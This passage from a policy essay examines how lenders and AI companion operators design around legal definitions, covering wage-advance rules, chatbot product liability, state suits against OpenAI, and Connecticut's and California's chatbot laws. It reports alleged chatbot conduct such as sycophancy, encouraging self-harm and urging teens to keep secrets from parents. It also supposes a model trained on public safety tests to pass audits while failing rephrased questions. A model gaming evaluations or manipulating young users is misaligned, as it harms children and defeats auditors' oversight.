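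The clearest danger of these plans is that people take several at once. In a study published in January 2025, the CFPB found that 63 percent of borrowers had more than one pay-later loan at once at some point in the year, and a third had used more than one company. Someone with six plans like the one for the boots owes $300 every two weeks, and each lender may know only about its own $50. People who used the plans also carried more credit card debt than others, but the plans may not be the cause, because people who already owe a lot have more reason to spread their payments. Pay-later users defaulted on only about 2 percent of these loans.

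### Advances on wages

Earned wage access lets workers collect part of their pay before payday. The CFPB's current opinion on these products (Federal Register, 2025) describes two versions. In one, the provider works with an employer and recovers the money through payroll. About 7.2 million workers used this version in 2022, receiving $22.8 billion in 214 million advances that averaged about $107. In the other, an app deals directly with the worker, usually estimates the wages earned so far, and takes repayment from the worker's bank account. About 3 million workers received about $9.1 billion that way.

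Providers don't usually charge interest. They earn money from employers, subscriptions, card transactions and fees for faster delivery, and many of the direct apps ask for tips. Suppose a worker takes $100 ten days before payday, pays $3 to get it at once and leaves a $2 tip:

annual rate = ($5 ÷ $100) × (365 ÷ 10) = 182.5 percent

A 36 percent annual cap would allow a charge of 99 cents on a ten-day advance of $100. A worker who pays $5 for that advance every two weeks pays $130 a year. Providers can object that an annual rate exaggerates the cost of a single advance, but that objection is weaker when a worker takes advances regularly.

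The CFPB's position on whether the $5 is a cost of credit under American law has changed with the bureau's leadership. In 2020 the bureau said that an advance was not credit if it met several conditions, including that the worker paid nothing. In 2024 it proposed to treat most of these products as credit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFPB Restores and Enhances 2020 Interpretation* (2026). It withdrew that proposal in December 2025 and issued a new opinion that is more favorable to providers than its 2020 opinion.

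Goodwin's *CFPB Brings Clarity to Earned Wage Access Products* (2026) lists the four conditions that now take an advance outside the definition of credit:

- payroll data show that the worker has already earned the money
- the provider recovers it through the payroll process
- the provider has no claim against the worker if the deduction falls short
- the provider does not assess the worker's credit risk

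An app that estimates wages and debits a bank account fails this test. It can qualify by changing how it works, and the CFPB notes that some direct apps already use payroll records, collect through payroll or limit their claims against workers. At least one has the payroll company send part of each worker's pay to a separate account used only for repayment. These changes bring apps closer to the exclusion, but there is no evidence that providers made them for that reason. Most of the changes came before the December opinion, but after the similar conditions of 2020.

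Apps that fail the test may still escape the disclosure rules. K&L Gates' *To Z or Not to Z?* explains that, in the CFPB's view, tips and speed fees usually aren't finance charges even when an advance is credit. A provider that is repaid in one payment then has neither of the features that trigger the rules, a finance charge or more than four instalments. The military cap uses the same idea of a finance charge, so providers could argue that it doesn't protect soldiers who use these apps either.

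The CFPB's reading depends on the tip and the faster service being optional. That reading is fair if workers can easily decline both, but a worker who needs petrol money today may not see a free transfer in two days as an alternative. Courts may also disagree with the CFPB. The agency counted at least five federal district court opinions that had relied, directly or indirectly, on its withdrawn proposal.

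Some states take the opposite approach. The National Consumer Law Center's *Predatory Installment Lending in the States* (2025) notes that Illinois counts "so-called voluntary fees" towards its 36 percent cap on consumer loans. If an advance is a loan under Illinois law, a $2 fee counts towards the cap even if the company calls it a tip. Since February 2025, California has treated many of these advances as loans, and tips and speed fees as charges. Nevada and Missouri, by contrast, passed laws in 2023 under which advances from providers that follow the states' rules are not loans. A company can therefore offer the same app as credit in one state and as early pay in another.

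### When leaving the definition helps borrowers

Providers can argue that people are better off with these products than with the loans that lending laws were written to regulate. How far this is true depends on what the company had to change to keep its product outside the legal definition.

| Way of leaving the definition | What improves for the borrower | What harm can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Payday loan with a longer term | Smaller payments | A very high rate for many months |
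| Pay in four | No interest | Late fees and several debts at once |
| Wage advance that meets the CFPB's four conditions | No debt if the payroll deduction falls short | Fees, tips and repeated use |

A longer term isn't bad in itself. The Defense Department's 2014 report lists four signs of a good small loan: a rate of no more than 36 percent, a term of at least 90 days, repayment in instalments, and a check that the borrower can afford the loan. Lenders who lengthened their loans to fall outside the 2007 definition met the standard for length and often for instalments, but the loans in the CFPB's cases carried rates six to eight times the recommended maximum. If the rule had exempted long loans only when they were also cheap, lenders would have had a reason to sell better ones.

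The case for pay in four is stronger because the company has to give up interest. A shopper who pays on time borrows for free, whereas the average interest rate on general-purpose credit cards in 2018 was 24.5 percent for people with the worst credit scores. The CFPB's conditions for wage advances also protect workers. If a worker loses their job before payday, the provider cannot pursue them for repayment, while a payday lender could keep adding charges.

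Whether an advance saves money also depends on what the worker would have done without it. Suppose a worker pays $130 a year for 26 advances. The worker comes out $10 ahead if the advances prevent four $35 overdraft fees, but loses $95 if they prevent only one. The CFPB describes the advances as a way to avoid potentially more costly alternatives, but the large increase in their use doesn't show that they replaced overdrafts or payday loans. Workers may also be borrowing in months when they would otherwise have waited.

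The conditions of an exclusion can affect who pays for a product. Under the 2020 opinion, a provider that wanted to be certain its advance wasn't credit had to make it free to the worker, which gave the provider a reason to charge employers instead. The 2025 opinion dropped that condition, so a provider can now charge the worker $5 and still fall outside the definition of credit.

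## Rules based on outcomes: liability, foreseeable harm and duties of care

The laws in the previous sections first sort products into covered and exempt, so companies can avoid them by designing products that count as exempt. Outcome-based rules depend less on that sorting. The redesigned companion from the section on New York, which still has memory but no longer asks unprompted emotional questions, is a good test of these rules. On a literal reading, Article 47 no longer requires its operator to have a crisis protocol.

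### Regulating behaviour instead of robots

*You Might Be a Robot* (Casey and Lemley, 2020) makes the best-known argument against defining the technology. It says that nobody, including experts, has produced a decent definition of robots or AI, and that technical progress makes the task harder every day. Legislators have already written definitions that cover things they didn't intend to include, and some laws might even treat a person as a robot.

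Casey and Lemley's main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". A legislature could prohibit any kind of software from persuading a child to hide thoughts of self-harm from adults. A company could not avoid this prohibition by removing a feature from its companion chatbot, because the prohibition would depend on the chatbot's behaviour.

When a law must distinguish robots from other things, Casey and Lemley want courts to decide case by case using six functional criteria, an approach they call Turing's Razor. If a written definition is unavoidable, they say regulators should write it instead of legislators, and it should be as short-lived as possible. The American chip limits, which an agency revised after a year, come close to following that advice.

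Rules that ban conduct also need definitions, as the doubts about what counts as flattery under New York's Article 48 show. They can also be too broad if they don't specify whom they cover. For example, a state law that banned anyone from urging children to come back every day would apply to swimming coaches. Legislators usually solve this by naming the kind of business they mean, but then they have to define that business.

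### Chatbots as defective products

Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries that the defect causes. The injured person has to prove carelessness in a negligence claim but not in a strict liability claim.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was an early test of liability for chatbots. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google. The judge refused to dismiss most of her claims, assuming her allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

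The companies argued that the app was a service, not a product. The judge said that courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, but that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, giving characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and offering no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. On negligence, she held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty, because the defendants had released something that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk.

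These rules do not depend on a list of required features. A family suing the maker of the trimmed companion could point to its memory, its human mannerisms or its lack of a crisis referral. The redesign might even help the family's case. If internal emails showed that the company dropped the questions to avoid installing a crisis protocol, a jury could treat them as evidence that it knew of the risk.

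These claims are weakest where design is hard to separate from expression. A company can argue that the harm came from what a character wrote, and the judge in *Garcia* was only "not prepared" to call that output speech at such an early stage. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope or let their lawyers overrun the AI industry.

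An appeal in this case is unlikely to resolve the question. According to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026), Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and another by the family of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. The terms are sealed, so other companies cannot tell how much a defect of this kind costs.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their social media platforms and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but it shows that plaintiffs can win a claim over a platform's design without a statute that lists addictive features.

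The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state must pass. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and allows claims for medically recognised psychological harm. The claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts judge defects partly by foreseeable use, so calling a chatbot an office tool would not by itself rule out a defect if lonely people predictably confide in it. Under the directive's recitals, however, information is not a product, so European courts will probably face the same dispute over design and content.

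### Why liability may deter too little

American courts sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of an injury, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a crisis protocol would cost the operator of the trimmed companion $100,000 a year. Without it, there is a 2 percent chance each year of a death the protocol would have prevented, and a jury would value the loss at $10 million. P × L is $200,000, which is more than the protocol would cost, so omitting it is negligent.

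The operator may still save money by omitting it. If only one such family in ten sues and wins, the operator's expected bill is $20,000 a year, and it saves $80,000. A start-up with $500,000 in the bank can lose no more than that, so its expected bill is $1,000. New York's clause on corporate structures addresses companies that structure themselves to hold few assets, but not companies that simply have few. The risk of punitive damages and bad publicity makes the omission less attractive.

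Families lose such cases mainly because causation is hard to prove. If 100 of every 100,000 teenagers would have a serious mental health crisis in a given year without a chatbot, and 120 of every 100,000 teenage users did, the chatbot would have caused 20 of the 120 crises. The chance that it caused any particular one would be 20 ÷ 120, or 17 percent. A civil court normally requires more than 50 percent, so all 120 families would lose on statistics alone. Chat logs may help by showing what the chatbot encouraged, but a teenager who was already unwell would also have written to it about being unwell. The new EU directive lets a court presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

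Liability also comes long after the harm. Garcia's son died in February 2024, and the case settled almost two years later. A court can order a company to change its product for future users, but Lemley and Casey (2019) warn that ordering a robot to abstain from certain behaviour "won't be trivial in many cases". If a judge orders a company to ensure that its language model never encourages isolation, the model may still do so once in a million conversations.

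### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can bring cases under consumer protection laws without waiting for a bereaved family to sue. Every state prohibits deceptive trade practices, and most also prohibit unfair ones. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under that state's law. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state, and to adopt stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

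On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the suits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that this led users to trust it and spend more time with it. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had shared with it.

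These laws also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers can claim Article 47's exclusion for efficiency tools. A consumer protection law doesn't define chatbots, so it has no such exclusion, and it also covers the companion product with features removed.

Deception claims depend on what a company says, so an operator can weaken one without changing its app by adding a warning and no longer calling the app safe. Unfairness claims are harder to avoid. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A warning might persuade a court that an adult could have avoided the harm, but it would be less persuasive if the user was 13.

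According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI points to its protections for teenagers, for whom it introduced a version in August with stronger guardrails and parental controls. The company also told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. Some teenagers could still use it much more than that. If 95 percent spent 10 minutes a day and the other 5 percent spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

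No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations. OpenAI said it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". That position is reasonable, since Meta's settlement bound only Meta, which then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

### The foreseeability rule that Connecticut dropped

Connecticut considered a rule that would have applied before anyone was hurt. The April 2026 version of the bill, described in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), would have barred companies from offering a minor an AI companion if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was capable of any of eight things, including encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from seeking help, engaging in romantic interaction, and prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs over accuracy or safety. Families could have sued for punitive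 damages.

Under that version, the companion app would have gained nothing from removing features, because the bill covered any AI model that simulates human conversation. The app's treatment would have depended on what it could foreseeably do to a child. A general assistant could still have been exempt, because the bill excluded systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help.

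"Capable of" is a severe standard for a language model. If a chatbot encourages disordered eating once in a million conversations and holds a million a day, its operator can foresee about one such conversation a day. A strict reading of the rule would have kept almost every general chatbot from minors. In 2025, Governor Newsom had vetoed a California bill with similar wording because he thought it might have that effect. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, he promised to work on another bill instead.

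Connecticut replaced its proposed foreseeability ban before enactment, though Tobey and colleagues describe the ban as law in their comparison of twelve states. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) instead requires operators to take measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a list of harmful behaviours towards minors. It takes effect for companions on 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

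That wording lets the industry set its own duty. If most companies do little to stop their chatbots from making children feel guilty for leaving, a company that does equally little may still comply. Negligence law is stricter. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, an American appeals court held that a whole industry can be careless.

The Act also narrowed the definition, which now covers AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several interactions, subject to seven exclusions. The companion with features removed is still covered because it keeps its memory. If the company removed the memory too, it could argue that the product can't sustain a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that terms such as "evidence-based methods" and "inappropriate emotional dependence" are undefined, so operators will have to guess what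 satisfies the Act.

### Adam's Law: assess, reduce, audit

California's Senate Bill 1119 requires companies to look for risks themselves. OpenAI supported the bill, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Lecher reports that it is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the text.

From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must evaluate four kinds of harm:

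- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" any risk it identifies. This approach can cover features that no legislator thought of. If the trimmed companion's maker replaced the emotional questions with a virtual pet that looks sad when a child logs off, the law would require an assessment of the pet, provided it materially changed how the chatbot works.

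However, an operator has to reduce only the risks that its assessment identifies, which gives it a reason to assess less thoroughly. To counter this, the law requires operators to describe the methods they used. An operator that relied solely on public benchmarks must justify running no other tests.

The law also regulates specific features and behaviours. For children, an operator must by default switch off memory between conversations and push notifications, and limit chats to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The operator must also take reasonable measures against 14 behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest or suggesting that the child return often. These rules give companies more certainty than a general duty does.

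Independent auditors must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later, and then every two years. An earlier version, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, required annual audits. Operators with revenue below $500 million, which include most companion start-ups, need no audit until 2032. The auditor reports whether the company has adopted and followed suitable policies, and documents how it tested its safeguards. A chatbot could therefore pass even if children were harmed. The operator chooses and pays the auditor, but may not tie payment to the result. The public sees only a high-level summary.

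Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Injured children can sue over missing safeguards, but not over a careless risk assessment.

A draft of the bill went further and required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. The legislature removed that duty. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), business groups had opposed the bill unless it was amended, but this doesn't show that they caused the removal.

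### Borrowing anti-avoidance rules from tax law

Another option is to keep the feature list and add a general anti-avoidance clause. The United Kingdom adopted one for taxes in 2013. Officials can cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", but they must first consult an independent panel. Courts consider, among other things, whether the result fits the policy behind the tax. Since 2010, American law has used a different test for transactions to which its economic substance doctrine is relevant. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

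Katz's shoemaker, who gives his son $10,000 and borrows it back, would probably fail either test. A lemonade maker who cuts sugar would be safe under a British-style rule, because the change serves the levy's purpose.

For companion chatbots, a clause might let a court ignore a product change if one of the change's main purposes was to escape the law and the product still does the harm that the law targets. A companion that no longer asks its questions would then be treated as if it still did. Purpose would be hard to prove, however. A circular loan has no explanation other than avoidance, but companies remove features for many reasons, and the chatbot's maker could say that users found the questions annoying.

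Such a clause would also treat identical products differently. A company that removed the questions from its app would still need a crisis protocol, but a start-up that never built them could sell the same app without one, because a court would have no redesign to ignore. Judges could avoid this by comparing the product with the law's purpose instead of with its earlier version, as in Burk's proposal to borrow from patent law, but companies would then find it harder to predict whether the law covered them. A chatbot regulator with enough staff could reduce that uncertainty by issuing rulings in advance, as tax authorities do for some taxpayers.

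### Leaky houses and emissions tests

Governments have regulated outcomes in other fields, with some expensive failures. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code based on performance. Walls had to resist moisture adequately, and builders could choose how. Many builders put up houses with sealed, plaster-like cladding, little or no roof overhang and untreated timber frames. Water got into the walls, which could not dry out, and the frames rotted.

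In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that the total cost was NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$269,000 per home. The damage appeared years after inspectors had approved the buildings. By then many developers had dissolved their companies, so owners and local councils paid much of the cost. The performance code was only one cause, since a separate standard had begun to allow untreated timber. Still, a rule based on outcomes protects people poorly if the harm takes ten years to appear, and a child's dependence on a chatbot may also take years to become visible.

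Regulators could measure emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars immediately, but they tested the cars in a laboratory instead of on the road. American rules limited the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions to 0.07 grams per mile. Volkswagen's software recognised test conditions, such as an unmoving steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

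Volkswagen's use of "defeat devices" was evasion rather than a design-around, because American law prohibits them. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. A chatbot company could do something similar without clearly breaking a rule. It could train its model on the public test questions about self-harm until the model answered 99 percent of them safely, while the model still failed one in five questions phrased differently. Auditors can reduce this risk by writing their own questions and sampling real conversations, with privacy protections.

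### Small firms and vague duties

General duties also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $200,000 risk assessment is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $2 million. California responded by postponing audits for companies below its revenue threshold, but a small company's chatbot can hurt a child as easily as a large company's can.

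Vague rules are also open to constitutional challenge. The Ninth Circuit has blocked California's ban on using children's data in "materially detrimental" ways. Adam's Law is more specific, since it refers to severe harm to a reasonable child and mainly requires procedures. A company could still argue that the law's limits on praise and emotional support restrict speech. Liability claims about age checks or crisis referrals are less exposed to that argument than claims about a character's words.

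### Who owes the duty

Most of these rules still need a definition, because someone has to know who must assess a risk or pay for an injury.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | Position of the trimmed companion | Possible way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Maker or seller of a "product" | Liable if a defect caused the injury | Blame the words, not the design |
| Unfair-practices law | Almost any business that deals with consumers | Covered | Drop safety claims, for deception only |
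| Connecticut's Act | Operator of AI that can sustain a relationship | Covered | Remove memory or qualify for an exclusion |
| Adam's Law | Operator of a companion chatbot as SB 243 defines it | Covered | Keep children out, for most duties |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Company that redesigned to escape | Covered if a court finds that purpose | Never build the feature |

Adam's Law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, so who has to perform the audits depends on the disputed question of whether a chatbot without memory can qualify. Avoiding the law by excluding children, by contrast, serves its purpose if the age checks work. The 36 percent cap on loans to soldiers also depends on a definition, since it applies only to what counts as credit.

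Rules about who is responsible can create new gaps, as one of Connecticut's exclusions shows. It exempts a company that provides an AI system to another person or business to the extent that the company does not "solely determine" how the system is used. The legislature probably meant to exempt companies that supply models to other businesses. The company behind an app that lets each user invent a character and choose its role could argue that the user helps determine how the system is used. A court should reject this argument, because almost any companion app could offer such a choice, but the wording gives it some support.

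Unfair-practices law depends least on how a product is defined, because it covers nearly every company that sells to the public. A company therefore cannot avoid the law by removing a feature, but it also cannot be sure in advance which designs a court will call unfair. The European Commission's power to designate AI models below its computation threshold is a compromise, because officials can add a product that the definition misses, and the company then knows that the rules apply to it.
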